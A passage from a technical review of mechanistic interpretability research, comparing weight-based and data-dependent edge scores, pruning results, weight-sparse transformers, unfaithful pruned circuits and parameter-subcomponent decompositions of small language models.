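Suppose a weight of 1 leads to a token with a probability of 0.5, and a weight of 4 leads to a token with a probability of 0.0001. When the source has an activation of 1, the small weight's score is $\tfrac12 \times 1 \times 0.25 = 0.125$ and the large weight's is about $\tfrac12 \times 16 \times 0.0001 = 0.0008$. The large weight has almost no effect because the token it promotes was very unlikely to come next.

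For each weight that leads to a feature, the researchers recompute the feature's activation without the weight and estimate how the change affects the output. This captures inhibition, because removing a weight that keeps a feature inactive turns the feature on. ERA and TWERA, which are rougher estimates of effectiveness, miss these inhibitory connections.

Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when one removes the weight. For a weight that leads to logit $j$, the change at one position is

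$$\Delta \ell = \log\!\big(1 - p_j (1 - e^{-sw})\big) + s w\, \mathbf{1}_{j = t} ,$$

where $t$ is the correct next token and $\mathbf{1}_{j=t}$ is 1 if $j$ is that token and 0 otherwise. Consider a weight of 1 to a token that has a probability of 0.5 with the weight in place. Removing the weight raises the loss by 0.62 where that token is correct and lowers it by 0.38 where it isn't. The weight is therefore helpful only if the token is correct more than 38 percent of the time in such contexts.

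Most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others, so finding out which effect is larger takes a lot of data. Computing helpfulness takes little compute for the three families that lead to logits but a lot for the others. The researchers therefore calculated effectiveness for all 331 million weights, using about 537 million tokens, and helpfulness only for selected weights and random samples.

### Large weights that harm and large weights that help

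The main example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", which appears in a capitalized paper title in the training data. After the token "IN", the model correctly predicts "E", although none of its three paths to the output ranks "E" first. The direct path from the current token and position ranks "Mrs" first, the attention path ranks "ely" first and the MLP path ranks "ATION" first. The model still predicts "E" because all three paths give it a fairly high score.

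The largest Tokens→Logits weight from "IN" leads to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. The second term of the helpfulness formula is therefore always zero and the first is always negative, so the weight can only make the predictions worse. It does little damage because other paths push "utions" down. Its effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the most effective weights from "IN".

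Sorting the same weights by effectiveness puts "T" first and "E" second, followed by other capitalized continuations. Sorting by helpfulness gives a similar order. Effectiveness separates the weights from "IN" much more sharply than size does. The highest effectiveness is about 10,000 times the median, while the largest weight is only about three times the median.

Some large weights are informative. One transcoder feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights lead to the Chinese full stop and to the bytes that begin Chinese characters. Its strongest negative weights suppress tokens such as "European". Sorting this feature's weights by effectiveness instead of size hardly changes the list.

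A feature for the endings of French and other European words falls between these cases. Its largest weights lead to Arabic-script tokens and are ineffective or harmful. Sorting by effectiveness moves them down, but some of the most harmful weights remain near the top among the helpful ones. High effectiveness means only that a weight changes the output, whether the change helps or harms.

A large weight can also be misleading when another input cancels its effect. Turner and colleagues examined a feature that is active on newlines in repeated blocks of code declarations. Its largest positive Tokens→Features weights come from positions in the text, but position also reaches the feature through attention, and the two inputs almost cancel. Their sum is never more than about 30 percent of the amount required to activate the feature, so the weights alone misleadingly suggest that it tracks position.

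The most effective weights into this feature come from newline and whitespace tokens, and the whitespace weights are strongly negative. Attention provides the evidence that the text is code, and the negative weights keep the feature from activating on whitespace that isn't a newline. In a graph of absolute weights, this feature would have strong edges to positions that barely affect it, and "IN" would have a stronger edge to "utions" than to "E".

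### Removing the least effective weights

To see whether these examples are typical, the researchers sampled 1,111 weights from all six families and measured their helpfulness on a billion tokens. The least effective weights had almost no influence on the loss. In the middle of the range, helpful and harmful weights were mixed. At the top, all the sampled weights were helpful, and in each family the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. When they sorted the weights by size instead, only some families showed a similar gap.

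They then removed weights from the whole model, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text. The full model's loss was 3.38 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms). Removing 45 percent of the weights raised it by 0.00015, removing 70 percent by 0.011, and removing 85 percent by 0.070, which is about 7 percent higher perplexity.

Removing the smallest weights first did much more damage at every level. The same was true within individual families of weights, except for the negative Features→Logits weights. Weight size is therefore a poor guide to which connections the model needs, even in a network that can do without most of them.

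The data-based score has an advantage in this test because it estimates changes in the output, and the test measures a loss that depends on the output. But an edge should capture effects on the output if clusters are to reflect what a network does. The held-out text came from the same collection as the training data, so the result is weak evidence about unusual inputs. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that interference weights help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a network fail. They think one can probably ignore interference weights when studying alignment, but say they are not fully convinced.

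### Why the graph stays dense

Turner and colleagues hoped to find a sparse model whose remaining connections people could interpret, but they did not find one. Keeping only 1 percent of the virtual weights, about as many as the original model has parameters, badly damaged performance.

They took another random sample, of 7,765 weights, to estimate how many connections the model benefits from. On average, 47.6 percent of the weights lowered the loss and 12.7 percent had no effect. Tens of percent of the weights had a statistically clear benefit, which amounts to tens of millions of connections for a single layer.

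Most of these benefits are tiny. An estimated 2.43 percent of weights account for 90 percent of the total helpfulness in the sample, and 13.6 percent account for 99 percent. In the full graph, those shares would be about 8 million and 45 million weights. Even 8 million is nearly three times the size of the original model, but it would be a considerable improvement if most of those weights were easy to interpret.

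The 2.43 percent figure is uncertain because it depends on about 190 sampled weights. A sample of this size could easily miss the rarest and most helpful weights, in which case fewer weights might account for most of the benefit.

The researchers pruned the graph but never clustered it, so their results don't show which score would give better clusters. A dense graph can still have clear clusters if most of its edges are very weak. Effectiveness varies over ten orders of magnitude, so a few strong edges would largely determine the n-cut. Virtual weights vary much less in size, so a large number of medium-sized edges, many of them useless, would influence the result. This is a reason to expect clusters based on effectiveness to reflect the computation better, but nobody seems to have tested it on this model.

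### Better scores or better units

Turner and colleagues conclude that finding better units matters more than finding a better edge score. Helpfulness measures the effect of a single weight about as directly as possible, and by this measure tens of percent of the weights seem to be useful. Pruning by effectiveness can already bring the graph to a similar density before the loss rises much, so a more accurate score would remove few additional edges.

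Different units could make the same computation sparse. For example, the model may have learned a rule that tokens which end words precede tokens which begin them. That rule takes a separate connection for every such pair when the units are single tokens, but it might take only one if one unit represented word endings and another represented word beginnings. Some of the transcoder's features also respond to several unrelated things, so the current units are not ideal.

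However, the argument relies on removing weights one at a time. Two weights that have the same effect might each seem unimportant because the other compensates, or many slightly helpful weights might be unnecessary if the right others are kept. A score that accounts for these interactions could identify a smaller set of weights.

*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence for this from a version of the toy network with 128 inputs and 16 dimensions. Its method learns a ranking of all the weights by repeatedly choosing a random number $k$ and adjusting the ranking so that the network works well with roughly the top $k$ weights. The paper compares this method with rankings by weight size, ERA, TWERA and how often two units are active together.

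The learned ranking was much better at identifying the connections that the researchers had built into the task, and so was expected gradients, a variant of integrated gradients that samples random points along the path. When Arora and colleagues kept only the weights that the learned ranking placed highest, the pruned network had a lower loss than the complete one because it left out harmful weights. A better score can clearly help when the units are already correct, as in this toy network, but it is less clear how much it would help in a transformer with imperfect features.

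An existing model can also be decomposed into sparser units. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate each weight matrix $W$ as a product $AB$ of two matrices that are mostly zeros. Each column of $A$ and the matching row of $B$ form a new unit that reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. In models up to Qwen3.5-27B, circuits for simple tasks needed fewer connections with these units than with transcoders that matched the original model equally well. Yan and colleagues used exact factorizations without zeros as a control and concluded that the advantage comes from the sparse connections and not from factorization alone.

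### Training a model to have few connections

One can train a model to have few nonzero weights instead of searching for unnecessary weights after training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this with small models trained on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest entries of every weight matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the number of entries they kept, until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models.

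This procedure also selects weights by size, but the network can adapt to the selection. Important connections have to become large enough to be kept, and the model has to work without the rest. The zeros also make the individual coordinates of the residual stream meaningful, unlike in ordinary transformers, because rotating the stream would make most of the zeros nonzero. Individual neurons and coordinates are therefore much more reasonable units for a weight graph.

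To find the circuit for a task, Gao and colleagues searched for the smallest set of units that could perform it with every other unit fixed at its average activation. The 20 tasks were simple, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. At the same task loss, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with a similar overall loss. Removing only the circuit from the model severely damaged performance on its task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

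The circuit for closing strings has 12 units and 9 connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double quotes, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the string. The circuit's two neurons and two attention channels have only 41 connections to the whole network, so the researchers think one could find this circuit without choosing the task in advance. They are less hopeful about a circuit that tracks how deeply lists are nested, where six channels have 283 connections.

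The nesting circuit still gives good evidence that such explanations can be accurate. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, so Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list incorrectly. The complete model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models with the same ability, and the researchers have not scaled them beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters while keeping the circuits interpretable. They also trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned maps between their activations. Changing the sparse model's unit for the type of quotation mark changed the dense model's prediction too, but they describe these results as preliminary.

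### Circuits that the full model doesn't use

A small circuit can perform a task without showing how the full model does it. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) replicated the method with two-layer models trained on simple stories. The sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one for two tasks that involve matching pronouns to names. On a third task, distinguishing questions from statements, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and by a smaller margin.

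Drori then found four signs that the circuits misrepresent the models:

- Pruning found a circuit of about 30 units for a nonsense task, in which sentences about a male name had to end in "is" and those about a female name in "when". The ordinary pronoun task needed about 10 units.
- In the complete model, one attention head looked back at the name to choose the pronoun. In the pruned circuit, the same head attended equally to every token.
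- Some units changed their role. One was active on male names in the complete model and on female names in the pruned one.
- Some circuits behaved differently from the model on slightly different prompts.

The last problem appeared in sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". During pruning, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could match the pronoun to the first name or choose the opposite gender to the second. Drori repeated the pruning 100 times and kept the 77 circuits that performed well. When both names had the same gender, many of these circuits gave the wrong pronoun, although the complete model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81 percent.

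Normalization may be one cause. Removing most units shrinks the residual stream, and the final normalization then amplifies whatever is left, so a few units that contribute only slightly to the right answer in the complete model can seem sufficient. Preventing this made the circuits much larger, and they generalized better in one model but worse in another. A commenter on the post suggests that pruning can also select units whose removal cancels out, and recommends testing a circuit while an adversary chooses which of the other units to remove.

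Drori blames the pruning method and says the results have little bearing on whether sparse training is useful. The experiments also replaced removed units with zero instead of their average, which gave smaller but possibly less faithful circuits, so the experiments do not directly test the circuits Gao and colleagues published. But they show that passing a sufficiency test is weak evidence when an algorithm has searched for units that pass it. The same would apply to a cluster if someone adjusted its boundary until it could perform a task alone.

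Studying single weights in the complete model avoids the pruning problem. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, removed one MLP weight at a time and had a language model describe the contexts where removing it changed the predictions. They tested each description by keeping the weight only in contexts that fit it and, separately, only in all other contexts. A description passed if the first recovered at least 75 percent of the lost performance and the second at most 25 percent.

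On new text, 15 percent of the nonzero weights sampled from the model of Gao and colleagues reliably passed the test, compared with 9.6 percent from Drori's sparse model, 1.5 percent from Drori's dense model, and 0.4 percent from Pythia-70M. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with the largest effects on the loss passed. Sparse training therefore seems to give more of the weights an identifiable role, although most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still failed. Some of those weights may have roles that the descriptions couldn't express, because the descriptions could refer only to nearby tokens.

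### More modular weights without simpler circuits

Removing weights after training may not have the same benefit. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) pruned the vision transformer DeiT-III and retrained it to recover accuracy. To measure how modular each MLP was, Zhang clustered its graph of absolute weights and subtracted the graph's n-cut from the average n-cut of shuffled copies, much as Filan and colleagues did. The difference rose from 0.27 in the original model to 0.54 with 70 percent of the weights removed, and to 1.03 with 90 percent removed.

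Zhang also looked for the smallest set of units that could reproduce the model's decisions about each of 100 image classes. In the original model, these circuits contained 15.0 percent of the units on average. In four models pruned with the main method, the circuits were 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points larger, and circuits for different classes overlapped at least as much relative to their size. The weight graph had become easier to divide without the parts of the model that recognize different classes becoming more separate.

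The circuits did identify weights that matter for each class. In a model that was pruned but not retrained, restoring the weights removed from a class's circuit undid most of the damage to that class, while restoring the same number of weights elsewhere helped much less.

The pruned circuits contained three to nine times fewer weights than the original ones, but only because Zhang had removed weights throughout the model. The 16-fold reduction that Gao and colleagues report may have the same cause, since they measured circuits by their number of connections. This probably doesn't explain all of it, because Drori counted units and still found smaller circuits on the two pronoun tasks. Limiting a model's connections during training may change how it organizes its computation, while deleting connections afterwards mostly leaves the existing organization in place.

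## Static and data-dependent interactions between parameter subcomponents

The nodes of a graph can also be pieces of the weights. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) divides the weight matrices of a small language model into simple parts that sum to the originals. It scores the connections between queries and keys twice, once almost entirely from the weights and once from the activations on a particular text. Both scores use the same nodes, so any difference comes from how the edge is defined.

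The model has four layers and a residual stream of 768 dimensions. Each layer has six attention heads and an MLP. The model has 67 million parameters, of which about 28 million are outside the embeddings.

### Dividing a matrix into subcomponents

The method writes each weight matrix $W^l$ as

$$W^l = \sum_c U_c^l\, (V_c^l)^\top + \Delta^l .$$

Each term in the sum is a subcomponent, a rank-one matrix that takes the dot product of the input with $V_c$ and multiplies $U_c$ by the result. The remainder $\Delta^l$ is the part of the matrix that the subcomponents don't capture, and training pushes it towards zero. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so the method can handle superposition, unlike the local interaction basis.

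A second network predicts the causal importance $g_c$ of every subcomponent at every token. An importance of 0 means that one can remove the subcomponent there, completely or partly, without changing the model's output. An importance of 1 means that one can't. During training, the method multiplies each subcomponent by a mask

$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\, r_c , \qquad 0 \le r_c \le 1 .$$

An important subcomponent stays at full strength, while an unimportant one can have any strength from 0 to 1. Training rewards low importance values but also requires the masked model to give the same output as the original. Training also penalizes subcomponents that are important very often, because a single rank-one matrix can combine two unrelated computations.

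The final decomposition has 9,972 subcomponents in use, and about 205 of them are important on an average token. Making more subcomponents available hardly changed the number in use, whereas transcoders trained on the same model used more features when they had more available.

However, the result depends on the random seed. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with different seeds and matched each subcomponent to its most similar counterpart across runs. The average cosine similarity between matches was 0.28, compared with 0.01 before training. They suggest that a network may have many equally valid decompositions, in which case the graph's nodes would depend partly on chance.

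### Searching for the most damaging ablation

The six-unit network shows why the masks need to cover every combination of unimportant subcomponents. On type 1 inputs, $t_2$ receives $3s_1 - 5c_1 = -2$ and outputs 0. Suppose one subcomponent contains the weight 3 and another contains −5. Removing both leaves the output at 0, so removing all the supposedly unimportant subcomponents at once would reveal no problem. But removing only the −5 makes $t_2$ output 3.

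A single subcomponent that reads $3s_1 - 5c_1$ and writes to $t_2$ passes the stricter test, because $t_2$ stays inactive when the subcomponent is scaled to any strength from 0 to 1. It is not important on either type of input. The decomposition would then separate the largest weights in the network from the weights of 1 that make the targets fire.

The stricter test also rules out a trivial solution in which every text gets its own subcomponent that reproduces the right output for that text. Such a lookup table would work with all the other subcomponents removed, but leaving some of them in would ruin the output.

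There are too many combinations of $r_c$ values to test them all, and random samples rarely include the worst ones. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore use an adversary, an optimizer that adjusts the values to change the output as much as possible. The decomposition is only partly robust to this adversary. The KL divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 optimization steps and 25.3 after 160.

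Complete resistance may not be desirable. Inactive subcomponents each add a little interference, which mostly cancels out. An adversary could keep only those that push the output one way, even though no realistic edit would do this. To make this selection harder, the researchers evaluate the decomposition with the same values of $r_c$ for a whole batch of texts.

Even without an adversary, the important subcomponents do not fully reproduce the model. Keeping only those with an importance above zero raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.94 and the perplexity by about 26 percent. The original model reached that loss after about 12 percent of its training.

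### Two scores for the same connection

Once the query and key matrices are sums of subcomponents, the attention score between a query at position $t$ and a key at an earlier position $t'$ is a sum over pairs, each with one query subcomponent $c$ and one key subcomponent $c'$. The contribution of a pair in head $h$ is its data-dependent interaction strength:

$$D_{cc'}(t,t',h) = (V_{Q,c}^\top x_t)\,\big(U_{Q,c}^{h\top} R_\tau\, U_{K,c'}^{h}\big)\,(V_{K,c'}^\top x_{t'}) .$$

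Here $x_t$ is the normalized residual stream, $\tau$ is the distance between the two positions, and $R_\tau$ is the rotation that the model's position embedding applies at that distance. The static interaction strength replaces the activations with the lengths of the directions that the subcomponents read:

$$S_{cc'}(\tau,h) = \sigma_c\,\sigma_{c'}\,\lVert V_{Q,c}\rVert\,\lVert V_{K,c'}\rVert\; U_{Q,c}^{h\top} R_\tau\, U_{K,c'}^{h} .$$

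The signs $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_{c'}$ come from data. Each is the sign of its subcomponent's average activation on tokens where that subcomponent is important. Bushnaq and colleagues admit that this is a slight cheat, but the weights alone don't determine the sign, because negating both $U_c$ and $V_c$ leaves the subcomponent unchanged.

The formula for the static score contains both the query and key matrices, so it avoids the scale problem that affects virtual weights into queries or keys alone. It also includes the lengths of $V_{Q,c}$ and $V_{K,c'}$, which cancels any rescaling between the two directions of a single subcomponent.

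Comparing the formulas shows how the scores are related. If $\hat V$ is $V$ scaled to length 1, then

$$D_{cc'}(t,t',h) = S_{cc'}(\tau,h)\,\big(\sigma_c \hat V_{Q,c}^\top x_t\big)\,\big(\sigma_{c'} \hat V_{K,c'}^\top x_{t'}\big) .$$

For a given pair with fixed activations, both scores therefore rank distances within a head in the same order, as long as the activations have their usual signs. Across different pairs, the two rankings can differ. A pair with a static score of 10 contributes 0.2 if its activation factors are 0.2 and 0.1, while a pair with a static score of 2 contributes 12 if its factors are 3 and 2.

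Bushnaq and colleagues compare the scores for particular pairs but don't report how well the two rankings agree overall. Agreement would be easy to measure in the second layer, which uses 15 query and 48 key subcomponents, or 720 pairs per head.

To compare heads, they standardize each head's static scores by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. They argue that differences in average and scale don't matter because each head has its own softmax, the function that turns scores into attention shares. Adding a constant to all of a query's scores does leave its attention shares unchanged, but scale matters because doubling every score makes attention more concentrated. A high standardized score in a head with weak scores may therefore exaggerate a pair's effect.

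### Attention to recent tokens

The scores are consistent for the pair of subcomponents that makes the second layer attend to recent tokens. Query subcomponent 316 is important on 96.7 percent of tokens and key subcomponent 329 on 99.8 percent. In several heads, their static score is high at short distances and weak or negative at longer ones.

Ablation supports this conclusion. Removing query subcomponent 316 greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had paid strong attention to them, while removing any other query subcomponent had no visible effect. Subtracting the pair's data-dependent contribution also removed attention to recent tokens on individual prompts. The weights are a good guide here because both subcomponents are nearly always active, so their activation factors are rarely zero.

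This example also shows a problem with using whole heads as units. One head in the layer gives about 60 percent of its attention to the previous token, and researchers would normally label it the previous-token head. But the same pair of subcomponents has a similar effect in other heads, and the labelled head also attends to punctuation through a different key subcomponent. A graph of heads would therefore split one behavior across several nodes and combine it with other behaviors.

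### The word "it" and a following verb

For more selective behavior, the static score shows which connections are possible but not when the model uses them. Query subcomponent 308 is active on forms of "to be" and similar linking verbs, such as "seems" and "remains", but it is usually important only after words like "it" or "there", as in "it is" or "there seems". After "she" or "they", it can be just as active without being important.

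The static scores suggest why. In the second layer, this query subcomponent has its strongest distance-dependent interactions with two key subcomponents, mostly in one head. Number 218 responds to "it", and number 485 responds most strongly to "there" but also to "here" and "it". If none of these words appears earlier in the text, the query has nothing to match, and the data-dependent scores of both pairs are low, while their static scores are the same on every text.

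The data-dependent scores also distinguish the two key subcomponents. In the phrase "make it probable", the pair that includes subcomponent 218 directs attention to "it", while the pair that includes 485 does not. A graph built from static scores would give each pair a strong edge on every input, as if its two members always interacted.

An interaction can have a high data-dependent score without being useful. The verb sometimes attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence, and Bushnaq and colleagues call the detector "overzealous". Their evidence for this pair comes from activations, attention patterns and predicted importances. They report a direct ablation for the recent-token pair but not for this one.

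All these examples come from the second layer, and the researchers suspect that the decomposition of this layer is "somewhat pathological". Only 848 of its subcomponents are in use, compared with 1,943 to 3,709 in each of the other layers, and its MLP subcomponents interact unusually often.

### Edges between layers

To follow a computation through the whole model, Bushnaq and colleagues build attribution graphs for single prompts. For a source $s$ and a target $t$, the edge is

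$$A_{ts} = g_s\, a_s \left(\frac{\partial a_t}{\partial a_s}\right)^{*} , \qquad a_s = V_s^\top x_s ,$$

where $x_s$ is the input to the source's matrix. The star means that gradients stop at every subcomponent except the source, so the edge covers only direct effects. This is the activation-times-gradient attribution used in transcoder graphs, with causal importance as an extra factor.

The extra factor removes edges from active sources that the model doesn't need. Since subcomponents share a limited number of dimensions, a text will slightly activate many that are unrelated to it. If a source has an activation of 4 and the gradient is 0.5, the edge is 2 when the source is important and 0 when it isn't.

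This filter handles inhibition better than a coactivation-based filter. A source that suppresses an unwanted signal stays in the graph if removing it would change the output. But its edge may still be missing, because the gradient through an inactive neuron is close to zero.

Like other attributions, these edges depend on the target's scale. For a graph of the whole dataset, the researchers correct this by adding up the attributions over all texts and normalizing:

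$$\hat A_{ts} = \frac{\sum A_{ts}}{\big(\sum g_s\big)\,\mathrm{RMS}(a_t)} .$$

Dividing by the source's total importance gives an average over the cases where the source is important to the model. Positive and negative attributions can cancel in this sum, so the researchers also define a version that ignores the sign of the target's activation. Clustering with either version would group subcomponents by measured influence, but their case studies use only single-prompt graphs.

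### Choosing between "her" and "his"

One of these case studies traces how the model continues "The princess lost" with "her", which it predicts with probability 0.586. Most prompts involve hundreds of important subcomponents, so the researchers held the subcomponents fixed and searched for a smaller set of importances that preserves this one prediction. A search using random and adversarial masks kept 150 subcomponents, while a search that removed everything outside the set kept 6.

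| Treatment of subcomponents outside the graph | Probability of "her", 150 subcomponents | Probability of "her", 6 subcomponents |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | 1.000 | 0.895 |
| Random strength | 0.999 | 0.969 |
| Adversarial strength | 0.443 | below 0.0005 |

The small graph seems to explain the prediction well. Four of its subcomponents form a path that carries information about being female from "princess" to "lost" through attention in the last layer. The other two respond to the verb and make an object pronoun more likely. Removing the path's attention output subcomponent from the full model changed the model's top prediction to "his". The six subcomponents also produced "her" when "lady" replaced "princess".

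However, six subcomponents give "her" a much higher probability than the full model does, which suggests they leave something out. When an adversary controls the other subcomponents, the prediction fails completely. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the small set can produce the answer but can't suppress the parts of the model that favor other words. The circuits that Drori found by pruning weight-sparse transformers had a similar fault.

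The two graphs differ in size partly because their settings differed. The penalty on importance was 1.0 for the small graph and 0.09 for the large one, and a higher penalty favors a smaller graph. A second case study, in which the model closes an angle bracket, gives a fairer comparison. With penalties of 0.1 and 0.05, the graphs had 14 and 158 subcomponents, respectively.

The bracket study also shows that removing everything outside a graph can make a necessary part look unnecessary. In the full model, removing the second layer's attention output subcomponents reduced the probability of the closing bracket from 0.547 to 0.015. In the adversarially pruned graph, the probability without them stayed close to 1 when the subcomponents outside the graph were also removed, but fell to 0.021 under adversarial masks.

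The researchers also traced "The prince lost his crown". Of the 150 subcomponents in the princess graph, 95 appeared at the same positions in the prince graph, including those that respond to the verb. The prince graph lacked the path that carries information about being female. When the model processed the princess prompt using only the six subcomponents from the small prince graph, it predicted "his", so male pronouns may be its default. These results are evidence that the two computations have a shared part and a separate part, but they come from only two very similar sentences.

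### Clusters based on joint use

The method for clustering subcomponents does not use edges. It groups subcomponents that are important on the same tokens, by looking for the shortest description of what the model uses. For $k$ clusters, the cost is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i \left( \log_2 k + \alpha\, r_i \right) ,$$

where $s_i$ is the number of tokens on which any member of cluster $i$ is important and $r_i$ is the number of subcomponents in it. The first term is the cost of naming the cluster each time the model uses it, and the second is the cost of describing its contents. The algorithm starts with every subcomponent on its own and repeatedly merges pairs of clusters, usually choosing one of the cheapest merges. It then selects the stage at which further merging would no longer reduce the cost.

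Consider two subcomponents that are important equally often. If $p$ is the share of one's important tokens on which the other is also important, merging them lowers the cost when

$$\alpha < \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{\log_2 k}{2} .$$

With 10,000 clusters and $\alpha = 10$, for example, $p$ must be above about 0.6.

Clustering subcomponents by joint use can give different results from clustering them by interaction. The query subcomponent for linking verbs is important at the token "is", while the key subcomponent it matches is important at "it". The algorithm counts joint use only at the same token, which gives no basis for grouping them, even though they interact strongly. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and mention induction heads, whose queries and keys may also work at different positions. Conversely, two subcomponents that are always important together can end up in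 one cluster even if neither affects the other.

The researchers made some attempt to compare the clusters with interactions. For two subcomponents in an MLP's input matrix, they multiplied how much their weights overlap on the same neurons by how often they are important and strongly active together:

$$I_{cc'} = \frac{\sum_i \lvert U_{ic}\rvert \lvert U_{ic'}\rvert}{\sum_i U_{ic}^2} \cdot \frac{\sum_x \lvert g_c a_c\rvert \lvert g_{c'} a_{c'}\rvert}{\sum_x (g_c a_c)^2} .$$

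Many of the large values occurred between members of the same cluster, and others involved a few subcomponents that interacted with almost everything. But the second factor measures joint activity, so clusters based on joint use would tend to score highly regardless of their weights. The weight factor alone would be a more independent check.

Bushnaq and colleagues rarely used the clusters because most subcomponents were understandable on their own. The bracket study includes one useful example, a cluster of value subcomponents from two layers that all respond to opening angle brackets. The researchers did not tune $\alpha$ carefully or test whether removing a whole cluster removes a capability.

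In *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, Mayner compared joint use with other similarity measures while keeping the decompositions fixed. Joint use recovered known mechanisms better than a measure based on output gradients, contrary to Mayner's prediction. This supports choosing joint use over gradient similarity, though neither measures one subcomponent's influence on another.

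### Editing the model by hand

If a subcomponent corresponds to a capability, changing it should change that capability and little else. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this with emoticons such as ":)" and ";)". They found six subcomponents in the third layer's MLP output matrix that respond to the first character of an emoticon but hardly respond to the same character elsewhere. Without further training, they replaced the usual output of one of these subcomponents with a strong write in the direction that makes the model predict "o". The edited model then tended to turn emoticons into surprised faces.

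They measured side effects as the KL divergence from the original model, both on the 20 tokens before and after each emoticon and on text where the subcomponent wasn't important. For comparison, they trained small additions to the same weight matrix, known as LoRA adapters, to make the same change while preserving nearby predictions. At a given level of success, adapters trained on 10 examples had smaller side effects than the hand edit near emoticons but larger ones elsewhere. Adapters trained on 947 examples had smaller side effects than the hand edit in both places. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* calls the side effects of the edit "similarly low" to those of fine-tuning but acknowledges a performance gap.

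The edit is reasonable evidence that the subcomponent reads a signal specific to emoticons. It gives less evidence about what the subcomponent originally wrote, since the edit replaced that part. It also doesn't show that the subcomponent was necessary for predicting emoticons, because five other subcomponents respond to emoticons too.

The measure of success also favors the subcomponent, because the researchers recorded how often the model predicted "o" only on tokens where the subcomponent was active. Any emoticons it missed would not count against the edit. The researchers describe the example as cherry-picked because they chose a task for which the model seemed to have a few dedicated subcomponents.

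### Why an attribution graph is not an explanation of the computation

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a full explanation of a network should be a runnable algorithm. An attribution graph does not meet this standard because nobody can calculate the model's output from the graph alone. Each edge gives the strength of a source's influence on a target for one input, but not the function that connects them.

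Suppose one target always equals half its source, and another equals the square of its source divided by 16. When both sources are 4, activation times gradient gives both edges a weight of 2. When both sources are 2, the first target is 1 and the second is 0.25. Someone with only the graph computed at 4 could not have predicted this difference.

The edge can also be an inaccurate measure of influence on the input where it was computed, as in the earlier example of a target with a ceiling. If an attention head already gives nearly all its attention to one token, the gradient is close to zero, but removing the source of the head's scores could still move its attention elsewhere. Transcoder graphs that freeze attention avoid this error.

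Some of the missing functions should be easy to describe because, apart from normalization, the inputs to query, key, value and MLP input subcomponents are linear combinations of earlier subcomponents' outputs. The functions are harder to describe for subcomponents that come after attention or after the MLP's neurons. Each MLP output subcomponent takes input from 3,072 neurons, and each neuron can respond to a combination of many input subcomponents. The researchers expect these combinations to be manageable, since unrelated computations would interfere if they interacted strongly, but their evidence is preliminary.

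They still consider attribution graphs useful as a basic picture of how information moves. They also think adversarial testing could make it possible to combine explanations of different prompts. If the set $S_1$ explains one prompt and $S_2$ another, the model should still give the right output on both when it keeps every subcomponent in either set. Ordinary pruning doesn't ensure this, because a subcomponent that matters only for the second prompt might disrupt the first. It is still unknown how much resistance to an adversary is needed to combine explanations of many prompts, and the current decomposition may not have enough.

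## Edge scores checked against ablation

Most of the attributions described so far estimate a connection's influence, and removing the connection is one way to check them. Turner and colleagues did this for single weights in a one-layer model. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) ran a coarser check on language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. It scored the edges between attention heads and MLP layers, then cut components off from later layers and measured the damage.

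### Two scores from one forward pass

The method runs the model once and holds the attention shares and MLP activations at their values on that text. The residual stream is a sum of vectors $c_k$, one for the token embedding and one for each earlier head or MLP. For a head that attends from position $q$, the edge from component $k$ is

$$E^{\text{attn}}_{k}(q) = \mathrm{std}_{s}\!\left( \frac{x_q^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, c_k(s)}{\sqrt{d}} \right),$$

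where $s$ runs over the positions the head can attend to and $d$ is the head's dimension. For an MLP with input matrix $W_I$, the edge is

$$E^{\text{mlp}}_{k}(q) = \lVert W_I\, c_k(q) \rVert .$$

The first score is a standard deviation because only differences between positions affect the attention shares. A component that adds 2 at each of three positions therefore scores 0, while one that adds 0, 0 and 3 scores 1.41. The second score is a norm because neurons respond to the size of their input, whether it is positive or negative.

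Both scores combine weights with activations by multiplying the receiver's matrix by the vector the source actually wrote. A virtual weight instead multiplies the receiver's matrix by the source's output matrix, which determines everything the source could write. The scores also avoid the scale problems of attention heads, because rescaling queries against keys, or values against outputs, changes neither $W_Q^\top W_K$ nor $c_k$.

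The MLP score is computed before the nonlinearity, so it includes inhibition, which integrated gradients can miss, but also excitation that never makes a neuron fire. For single neurons in the six-unit network, the score would equal the size of the attribution to the preactivation, and that attribution gave the same clusters as the weights.

### Cutting components off from later layers

Chen and colleagues computed the scores on 1,000 sentences from the Pile, a large collection of varied text. They added up each component's scores over all later heads and, separately, over all later MLPs. To test a component, they subtracted its vector from the input of every later attention layer, or of every later MLP, and measured the rise in perplexity on 200 other sentences.

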